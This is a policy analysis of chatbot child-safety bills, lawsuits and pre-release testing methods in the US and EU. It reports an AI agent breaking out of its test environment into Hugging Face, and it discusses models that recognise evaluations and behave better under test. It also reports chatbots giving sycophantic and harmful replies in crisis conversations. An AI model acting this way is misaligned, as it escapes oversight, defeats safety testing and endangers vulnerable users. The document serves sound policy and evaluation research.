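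By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta declined to comment. In a separate suit, plaintiffs with the opposite concern allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. If that theory has any merit, the companies might prefer a judge's order to a voluntary agreement among themselves.

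### Children or rogue agents?

Regulators first took an interest in testing because of harm to children and other vulnerable users. The FTC asked about pre-release testing ten months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the attorneys general asked for tests and audits seven months before it. Iowa was preparing to investigate OpenAI by May, Florida sued on 1 June, and the 42-state subpoena followed on 12 June. OpenAI would probably have faced more state suits even if its agent had stayed in its test environment.

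The attempts to stop or control new development came only after July. A comparison of three companies suggests that the agents mattered more there.

| Company | Prominent suits over harm to children | Reported agent incidents | What happened in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Yes | No | Not named among the recipients of the FTC's October demands, and not a defendant in the nonprofits' suit |
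| Anthropic | No | Yes | Received an FTC demand and became a defendant in the nonprofits' suit |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Received both, along with most of the state suits and Florida's motion |

Anthropic's case shows that agent incidents could attract this scrutiny even when a developer had no history of suits over children. Character.AI's case shows less, because it isn't a frontier developer and, as Bot Mutiny reported, its maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, two days before the FTC sent its demands. The Alabama subpoena and the 15-state letter also relied on the break-in and did not depend on harm to a child. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the November suit as a response to bioweapons and cyberattacks.

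The chatbot cases probably sped up the wider action. Florida could ask for a halt to new models in September because it already had a case open, and Iowa could add its count on agents to a suit it had been preparing since the spring. Some of the same people are involved in both efforts. Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general when the state helped lead the December 2025 letter on chatbots, filed the nonprofits' suit eleven months later. But the break-ins would probably have led to a suit like the nonprofits' even without the chatbot cases, since its central evidence is that the companies lost control of their agents and had themselves warned about what more capable models could do.

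## Hearings and chatbot bills

Parents asked Congress for safety testing of chatbots ten months before OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. Three of them testified on 16 September 2025 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association also testified. Hawley had invited executives from Meta and other companies, but the companies declined, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*.

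### What the witnesses wanted

A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe said her son had become paranoid and harmed himself after using Character.AI. She wanted safety testing and third-party certification before companies release AI products to children. She also wanted families to be able to sue in open court instead of going to arbitration.

In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein (2025) asked Congress to require that any AI system children might use be independently tested before release for harm to users' psychological and social development. He also wanted companies to disclose their training data so that independent auditors could check it for bias and accuracy. This disclosure would show what data a model had learned from, but not which answers the reward model scored highly.

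Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, made four requests:

- age checks, and limits on companion features for under-18s
- legal liability for companies whose AI systems harm children
- mandatory safety testing and open reporting of safety failures
- no federal interference with states' own AI policies

The one request in Raine's (2025) *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* was that OpenAI either guarantee ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o immediately. No developer could honestly give that guarantee for a model whose answers vary between conversations, so in practice Raine was asking for a withdrawal. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT five months later.

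All five witnesses said chatbots need some kind of safety testing requirement, according to IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*. In a written statement, Raine criticises OpenAI for allegedly cutting GPT-4o's tests to a week but doesn't propose a testing law.

Outside groups can already test chatbots after release, but they take a legal risk. In written answers to senators that October, Robbie Torney said companies' terms of service create significant legal uncertainty for independent safety testers (Torney, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*). A law protecting these testers would place little burden on companies and give the public evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

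The senators were more interested in lawsuits. Dick Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, described a planned bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would let victims sue AI companies under federal law. He said taking the companies to court was the quickest way to solve the problem. Hawley said companies wouldn't change until they faced a jury.

### How the GUARD Act narrowed

In October 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *GUARD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill built around age checks. It would ban minors from using AI companions and make every chatbot disclose that it isn't human. The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved its rewritten version of the bill on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office.

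| Provision | October 2025 text | May 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account and an age check | Everyone who uses a chatbot | Everyone who uses an AI companion |
| Offence concerning suicide and self-harm | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that encourages, promotes or coerces it | Offering the public a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to do it |
| Maximum fine per offence | $100,000 | $250,000 |
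| US attorney general's power to investigate | Subpoenas for documents and testimony | No such power in the bill |
| Regulations | Any needed to carry out the Act | None on AI development beyond the bill's own duties |

The fines went up, but the committee removed most of the text that could have led investigators to examine how a model was trained. Without the words "design" and "develop", the offence no longer clearly covers a company that trains a model and supplies it for someone else's app. Character.AI, for example, would be responsible for a chatbot it built on another developer's open-weight model, but that developer probably wouldn't be.

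The offence still requires that a company knew what its chatbot did or recklessly disregarded it. Prosecutors would want the company's test results to prove that, and a grand jury could demand them. But the bill doesn't require testing, and a company that runs few tests leaves less evidence for prosecutors to find.

The disclosure rules cover assistant chatbots too. A company would have to program its chatbot to "ensure" that it never claims to be human. A notice on the screen wouldn't be enough, because the model might still claim to be human in a long role-play. The company would have to train or instruct the model not to, then test whether that worked. However, Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that disclosure may do little to protect users.

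### The other federal bills

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act two weeks after the hearing. It treats AI systems as products and lets individuals, states and the federal government sue over defective designs and missing warnings. It addresses training more directly than the GUARD Act does, because a plaintiff can argue that the developer should have trained the model differently. It also covers adults, but it applies only after someone has been hurt, and plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. The bill doesn't appear to have had a committee vote.

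The House of Representatives passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Most of the package concerns other services. For example, it would limit disappearing messages for minors and require age checks for pornography sites.

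The House left out a "duty of care", a central part of the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) that would require online platforms to treat children's safety as a primary consideration in designing their products. A duty of care can cover more of a product than a list of features, since a company might have to show how it weighed children's safety in choosing a design. But KOSA was written mainly for social media, so its effect on chatbots would depend on which services count as platforms.

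On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The committee approved one of them, KOSA, unanimously (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Several senators had called the House package "toothless". The Senate passed an earlier version of KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it didn't become law, so broad support in one chamber is a poor predictor of whether a bill will be enacted.

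Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff unveiled the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) on 23 June. The bill would set a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parents' control over chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Curtis said parents needed confidence that AI tools weren't fostering unhealthy emotional dependence. An age check can keep children off a chatbot without making the chatbot any less likely to cause dependence. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that the risk of dependence comes partly from the model's manner, so a serious rule on dependence would probably affect post-training.

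Several other bills take on one part of the problem:

- The CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would make companies offer "family accounts" through which parents control their children's chatbot use, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).
- A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).
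- The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban companies from training AI models on minors' personal information, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

The Youth AI Privacy Act is the most explicit about training, though it covers only the data.

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

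### California chooses the narrower bill

California's legislature passed two chatbot bills in September 2025. One of them, SB 243 by Senator Steve Padilla, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI, respond to signs of suicidal thinking by directing users to help, and filter sexually explicit material for minors. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

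Newsom vetoed the other bill, AB 1064 (the LEAD for Kids Act). It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. According to Governing, it would also have made companies stop chatbots from telling young users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or safety, a behavior known as sycophancy. A company could hardly have complied without testing its model for sycophancy and retraining it if it failed.

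LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025) reports that technology groups preferred SB 243 to AB 1064. TechNet and other trade groups asked Newsom to veto AB 1064 because they found it vague, broad and burdensome. Newsom said the bill could unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots altogether.

His objection was reasonable given the wording. Suppose a company's tests found that its chatbot encouraged self-harm in one in 1,000 crisis conversations. The company could foresee that the chatbot was capable of doing so and would have to exclude children, even if the rate was far lower than any competitor's. Better tests would make this more likely, because they would find more of the rare failures. A law could avoid the problem by setting a maximum failure rate and a standard test. The veto is therefore weak evidence of whether a more precise rule on sycophancy could pass.

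SB 243 requires much less evidence from companies. Legislators removed third-party audits from the bill before passing it, although Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* credits California with auditing requirements. From July 2027, companies will instead report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on matters such as how often they refer users to crisis services. A high number of referrals could mean that the safeguards work or that many users are in distress, and the state will struggle to tell which without seeing the conversations or the tests.

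Audits came up again in January 2026, when OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their rival California ballot proposals into one that included independent safety audits. OpenAI's support suggests that it could accept some outside checking. But the auditors, like the monitor the Raines requested, might never need to look at training.

| Duty | Examples | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or age check | GUARD Act | Product |
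| Parental controls | CHATBOT Act | Product |
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | GUARD Act, KIDS Act, SB 243 | Product, possibly training |
| Crisis protocol | SB 243 | Product, possibly training |
| Liability for defective design | AI LEAD Act | Any, depending on the alleged defect |
| Limits on training data | Youth AI Privacy Act | Training |
| Limits on sycophancy | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Training |
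| Independent audits | OpenAI and Common Sense Media's proposal | Depends on what the auditors check |
| Testing before release | AB 1064, in effect (vetoed) | Testing |

The bills that advanced furthest largely omit the testing that witnesses asked for. Age checks and disclosures are easier to write into law than testing requirements, and a regulator can see whether a company has adopted them. Companies had also already begun to offer them.

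### Is ChatGPT a companion?

A law limited to companion chatbots would have protected Adam Raine only if its definition covered a homework assistant that had gradually become a confidant.

The GUARD Act's first definition covered chatbots "designed to" encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. OpenAI could have replied that it designed ChatGPT as a general tool, and the government might then have needed records of the company's intentions. The May 2026 definition depends on how the chatbot behaves. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also do one of the following:

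- persistently express affection or attachment, or engage with the user's emotional disclosures
- keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity

A lawyer could use the chat logs to argue that ChatGPT met this definition with Adam. That is easier than proving what OpenAI intended, but it also means that nobody has to examine how the model was trained. The definition does give developers a reason to change their training. If OpenAI trained its models to be less affectionate and to avoid simulating a relationship, it would have a better case for offering them to teenagers. It would also need test results to show that the training had worked.

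SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, a definition that plausibly includes ChatGPT. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) points out that definitions based on conversational ability can also include tutoring and wellness apps. Many bills therefore exempt tools for customer service, research or work, but these exemptions are hard to apply to a chatbot that answers a billing question and then chats about something else. Torney had suggested the simpler approach of treating ChatGPT as a companion whenever someone uses it for emotional support. This matches how the harm arises, but a company can't know in advance which users will use it this way.

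### The exemptions companies wanted

Early in 2026, legislators in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska introduced very similar chatbot bills. They resembled a new Oregon law but were easier on companies in three ways, according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. The bills also limited who could sue, in some cases to the state's attorney general. And they applied the extra protections for minors only if the company had a certain level of knowledge of the user's age or the account holder was a minor.

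The exemption for chatbots inside other services could cover popular products from Google and Meta. Meta AI is built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, and it was the product Torney criticised most at the Senate hearing. In Common Sense Media's tests, only about one in five conversations with clear references to self-harm or suicide led to an appropriate crisis response. Teenagers who already have Instagram can reach Meta AI without downloading anything, so parents may be less likely to notice it than a separate app.

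Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Google didn't respond when Transformer asked about the exemptions and its part in drafting the bills. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said lobbyists were giving legislators the full text of bills. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said it hadn't seen a model bill and that Google had simply been consistent about what it wanted.

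The shared wording is good evidence that someone coordinated the bills, but it doesn't prove that Google wrote them. Supporting a bill also doesn't mean supporting every exemption in it. Idaho and Nebraska have since enacted chatbot laws, as have Oregon and Washington, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which sets out proposals for federal law, recommends disclaimers that chatbots aren't sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, "pause-and-direct" protocols for questions about self-harm, and evidence-backed guidelines for AI companies on how their products interact with minors. These measures would protect users, and the guidelines on interaction could also influence how models are trained.

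Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects to how the plan divides AI harms. Google proposes a special regulator for frontier AI, meaning models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, and would leave more familiar harms largely to existing law. The officials with the expertise to examine a model's training would then look for weapons and cyberattack risks, while other officials checked what the same model said to teenagers. This would keep harm to children from becoming a reason to examine how a company trains its models, although there is a case for separating the work, since a psychiatrist and a cybersecurity expert test for different things.

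The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model for legislators from the privacy group EPIC, treats chatbots as products and protects adults as well as children. It fits the known cases better than a bill limited to minors.

### The case against bans and age checks

Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that legislators are reusing ideas that failed for social media. Ambrose says that bans cut children off from useful tools, and that age checks for all users inconvenience adults and make companies collect more personal information. ITIF would rather have parents mark a child's device once, so that apps and websites could recognise the user as a child. It also recommends better parental controls, more research, and rules for conversations in which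 a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

The strong objection to age checks is that a company has to check every adult user's age to keep out one 15-year-old, and the GUARD Act would freeze every existing companion account until its owner passed the check. The Trump administration's March 2026 framework endorsed parental controls. But ITIF's device flag is optional, so it would probably miss families that don't already use parental controls.

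ITIF also tells legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy". It is partly right, because no study has shown that sycophancy causes suicides, but the experiments with real users give legislators some reason to worry about it. If legislators drop age bans and don't address sycophancy, they mostly have parental controls and crisis protocols left, which do little for a delusional adult whose chatbot agrees with him.

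A rule on sycophancy might not survive a First Amendment challenge. Courts have struck down or blocked many state laws on children's online safety on First Amendment grounds, and Axios describes even the CHATBOT Act's family accounts as an early test of whether Congress can do better. Requiring companies to run tests and report the results would be easier to defend, although they could still object to compelled disclosures.

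### What a child-safety exemption protects

PYMNTS reports that legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills since 2025 on chatbot safeguards and on AI in areas such as health care. Companies dislike having to follow many different laws, and some in Congress want a federal law that would override the states' laws, which is known as preemption. Preemption proposals have repeatedly made an exception for child safety.

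The exception first mattered in the summer of 2025, when Republicans tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. A late compromise spared child-safety laws unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated the compromise, withdrew her support because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December, President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a law overriding state AI rules, again with an exception for child safety. According to MultiState, his administration has since asked Congress not to preempt state laws that protect children from harmful chatbot interactions.

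If Congress passed such a law, a state could still ban romantic role-play with minors, and could probably require companies to test any chatbot open to minors for emotional reliance before release. Retraining a model after a bad result would help adults too, because they largely use the same underlying models as teenagers. But the exception would not cover state requirements to test for delusions in adults or for hacking. A clause like the one on undue burdens would also give companies an argument against any expensive test, even one meant to protect children.

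The exception therefore lets states regulate testing only if they do it for minors. It might also make preemption easier to pass by satisfying legislators who care about children but not about AI more generally. So far, however, concern for children has helped protect all state AI laws from preemption, including those on frontier models. The House left preemption of state AI laws out of its June 2026 package. Even so, 44 attorneys general warned that the package could limit their power to enforce stronger protections for children, though its supporters say states could still go further. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios' *AI+ Government* that a weak federal law combined with preemption was a "nonstarter".

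Senate negotiators' September 2026 draft would override state AI laws and, in exchange, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. States would lose much of their power to experiment, but no chatbot law allows the government to stop a model's release. Whether this blocking power would help vulnerable users depends on whether "unsafe" includes the way a model treats someone in distress.

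### After the midterm elections

Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, and control in Congress will change in January. The new majority will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a vote. Chairs can also start the process of issuing subpoenas, so companies that declined to appear in 2025 could be forced to send executives or hand over test results. Subpoenas could produce public evidence about training sooner than the lawsuits do.

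New laws will be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. That favours narrow measures that the White House has already endorsed, such as parental controls. Broader bills like KOSA and the AI LEAD Act also have Republican supporters, but the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor because Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

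## What a testing requirement would demand, and of whom

Legislators who want companies to test chatbots before release have to decide who plays the vulnerable user, who grades the replies, and how many bad replies are too many. Researchers have published several tests of this kind since 2025. Laws on frontier AI already make some of the same companies assess their models, but legislators wrote those laws to address weapons and AI systems that escape human control. They usually don't cover a chatbot's conversation with a suicidal teenager.

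### Running a test

A tester first describes an imaginary user, including their age, mental condition, way of talking and how their crisis unfolds. An AI model plays this user and talks to the chatbot for a set number of turns. Clinicians, or another AI model using written criteria, then grade the chatbot's replies. The tester compares the grades with a pass mark and repeats the test when the company changes the chatbot's model.

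Staff at Singapore's technology and media regulator did most of this with chatbots that the public already uses. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) invented six users, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. Each had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. An AI model played each version in ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots, three of them Character.AI characters, for a total of 960 conversations. GPT-5.4 then checked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or standing in for professional care.

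| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0% to 92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The pass mark matters a great deal. A regulator who allowed no harmful behaviour would fail every chatbot in the table, because even the best, Claude Sonnet 5, had at least one instance in 46.7% of its conversations. Testing each chatbot in 120 conversations is more than enough to separate Character.AI from Claude, but it isn't enough to rank the two best chatbots, because a gap of 20 bad conversations against 12 could easily be due to chance.

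Liao and colleagues tested finished apps, so they can't tell whether the failures came from training, the system prompt or the product's design. To find out, a regulator would also need to test the model without the system prompt and filters, and usually only the developer can provide that access.

The user's stated age can also change the result. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, gave models questions in the style of children aged 7 to 11. Hints that the user was a child improved the scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age improved them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. So a test that states the user's age will overrate a product that often lacks that information in real use. ChatGPT's age prediction failed to identify testers as minors when they wrote that they were 13, so a fair test would include children misclassified as adults.

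Companies change chatbots so often that a full test after every change would be excessive. A regulator could require a short test after a new system prompt and a full one after retraining. The short test would only catch large increases in the failure rate, though. If an update raised the rate from 1% to 1.5%, running 1,000 conversations before and after probably wouldn't show it, but running 10,000 would show it clearly.

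### Whether the graders agree

The experts who advised Liao and colleagues reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but didn't grade the conversations, so nobody knows how often clinicians would agree with GPT-5.4's grades. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked how often clinicians agreed with the grades in VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. These researchers all work at Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test.

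Researchers simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians graded each one on five points, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user towards human help. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-4o graded the same conversations, its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81.

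Those are good scores for such a subjective task. But when clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best grade and the worst. The four AI graders also caught only 77% to 85% of the cases the clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead of simulated users. They took 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 people who had reported psychological harm, showed other models each excerpt up to a given message, and graded each model's next reply. The drawback is that the next message always comes from the old transcript, so the user can't react to the new reply, and a model that would have calmed the person down early gets no credit for it.

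The original replies scored 86.2% for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored only 50.3% when the researchers reran it on the same conversations. They had picked conversations in which the first replies were bad, so a second attempt was likely to look better. The fairer comparison is between GPT-4o's 50.3% and GPT-5.4's 15.6%, which is still a big improvement. Families who want to compare GPT-4o with a later model in court should rerun both for the same reason.

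Both of these tests mostly concern adults. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 500 prompts about risks to children and found failure rates of 2% to 58%. Only four of its 12 risk categories cover harm to a child who is using the chatbot, such as emotional dependence, while the rest cover someone using a chatbot to harm a child. The test also doesn't penalise needless refusals, so a chatbot that refused every prompt could score well while leaving a distressed child without help.

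| Test | Who was compared | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| VERA-MH | AI grader with clinicians' consensus | 0.81 |
| DelusionEval | AI grader with human labels | 0.57 |
| CAREBench | Parents with one another | 0.53 |

These tests can still be useful despite the low figures, because random grading errors matter less in an average over thousands of replies. These errors are a bigger problem if a company narrowly fails and a regulator wants to keep its model off the market.

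### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a company runs 10,000 simulated crisis conversations and finds no dangerous replies. If the true share of conversations that go wrong is p, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − p)^10,000

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The company can therefore rule out failure rates above 0.03% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could be anywhere below that. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of conversations.

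Bentley and colleagues, citing OpenAI, say about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week indicate a suicide plan or intent. If each had one such conversation, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 360 dangerous conversations a week. To rule out more than 12 a week, OpenAI would need to test about 300,000 conversations and find no failures.

An imperfect grader loosens the limit. If it misses one dangerous conversation in five, finding no failures in 10,000 conversations still allows a rate of up to 0.0375%, or 450 dangerous conversations a week. Graders also raise false alarms, so people would have to check reported failures before anyone acted on them.

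The length of the conversations matters even more. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is:

- 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, over 20 turns
- 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%, over 200 turns

A company could therefore run a 20-turn test, report that 98% of conversations were safe, and still have a chatbot that fails almost one heavy user in five.

The 18% figure is right only if every reply carries the same risk and one bad reply doesn't make another more or less likely. Neither is likely to be true. Suppose a tenth of the replies are dangerous in 1% of conversations, and none are in the rest. The average risk per reply is still 0.1%, but only about 1% of 200-turn conversations contain a dangerous reply. But the risk can also grow as a conversation gets longer. In *DelusionEval*, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and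 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Measuring the risk of a 200-turn conversation therefore requires testing conversations of that length.

The 0.03% limit also assumes that the simulated conversations are a fair sample of real ones. Ten thousand conversations with six invented users reveal much less about other people than about those six. *SimAI* (2026) reports long conversations with 42 simulated vulnerable users, which is better, but also warns that the findings may not carry over to real people. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' way of communicating at an average of 2.9 out of 5. How openly those users talked about their distress matched the designers' instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. This matters because people who only hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest to recognise.

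### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study noticed that simulated users tended to repeat themselves, which a model could recognize as a sign of a test.

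Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 1% of real crisis conversations but never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises 80% of the test conversations, its measured failure rate will be 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. Adding more test conversations of the same kind will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

Testers can make a test harder for a chatbot to recognize by using real transcripts, as Moore and colleagues did, and by keeping the test conversations secret. They can also compare the results with a sample of the chatbot's real conversations, graded in the same way. If the chatbot does much better in the test, something is wrong with the test. Only the company has those real conversations, and users would need privacy protection before it shared any of them.

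### Which harms the laws count

The laws and bills closest to a testing requirement cover either chatbots or frontier models. Those on chatbots address harms to minors and vulnerable users but mostly require little testing. Those on frontier models require more assessment, but of other harms. Frontier laws often define the models they cover by the number of calculations used in training, because that number is easy to measure and roughly tracks a model's capability.

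| Law or bill | Companies covered | Harms that count | Testing or disclosure | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Suicide and self-harm, sexual content for minors | Disclosure of crisis procedures, yearly reports | Nobody |
| California's AB 1064 (vetoed) | Companies offering companion chatbots to children | Self-harm and other harms to a child, including through sycophancy | Testing, in effect | No regulator, but companies couldn't offer an unsafe chatbot to children |
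| California's SB 53 | Developers using over 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds | Disclosure of the company's own safety framework and assessments | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Disclosure, with faster incident reports | Nobody |
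| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally above 10^25 calculations | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and other large-scale risks | Testing by the developer, with outside evaluators in many cases | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill) | Developers using over 10^26 calculations | Loss of control, weaponisation, threats to infrastructure and similar dangers | Testing in a federal programme | A developer that won't take part can't release its model |

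SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them publish the evidence. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say that its purpose is to produce evidence for later policies and that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. A company has to follow the framework it publishes, so a promise to run a test can become binding, but SB 53 doesn't require any company to promise to test for emotional dependence.

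The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to a single incident. Suppose a badly trained chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year. The total is above 50, but these would normally count as 60 incidents with one death each. A lawyer could argue that releasing the model was the single incident. Even so, the model must also have done one of the things the law lists:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
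- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Encouraging a suicide doesn't easily fit any of the categories SB 53 lists. California treats it as a separate crime from murder. So lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to one wouldn't bring the chatbot cases under the law unless legislators also added to the list.

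The $500 million annual revenue threshold excludes other companies. Character Technologies almost certainly never came near it, so SB 53's main duties would not have applied to the company even if the law had covered suicide.

### Europe's "harmful manipulation"

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer. Signatories must assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", which the code describes as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The code refers to influence over several turns of conversation, which is relevant to chatbots.

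The word "strategic" is a problem because a sycophantic chatbot may have no strategy. The reference to large populations is also a problem, because a conversation with one teenager doesn't target a population. A regulator could argue that a model used by hundreds of millions of people affects a population through its many separate conversations. That argument is reasonable for a recurring behavior such as sycophancy, but weak for a single suicide.

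Other parts of the EU rules fit better. The code lists public mental health among the risks companies should consider in addition to the four it names. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which can include a single death. It also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies to companies of any size, but a regulator would have to prove the manipulation or exploitation. None of these rules requires a chatbot to pass a standard suicide test before release.

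### Federal testing in December 2026

The US government tests frontier models through a voluntary scheme that focuses on hacking. President Trump created it in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order required agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

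Outsiders can't easily check how well the voluntary framework works. The White House finalised it in August but still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors because they don't depend on developers for money.

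In October the data company Scale AI released a test of chemical risks from AI models that it had made with CAISSI, the federal AI standards centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). There doesn't appear to be a federal test of how models treat children or people in crisis.

A separate agreement could eventually cover more. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline to finish.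 The published commitments don't mention children, though an auditor with broad access could ask for the results of a company's mental health tests.

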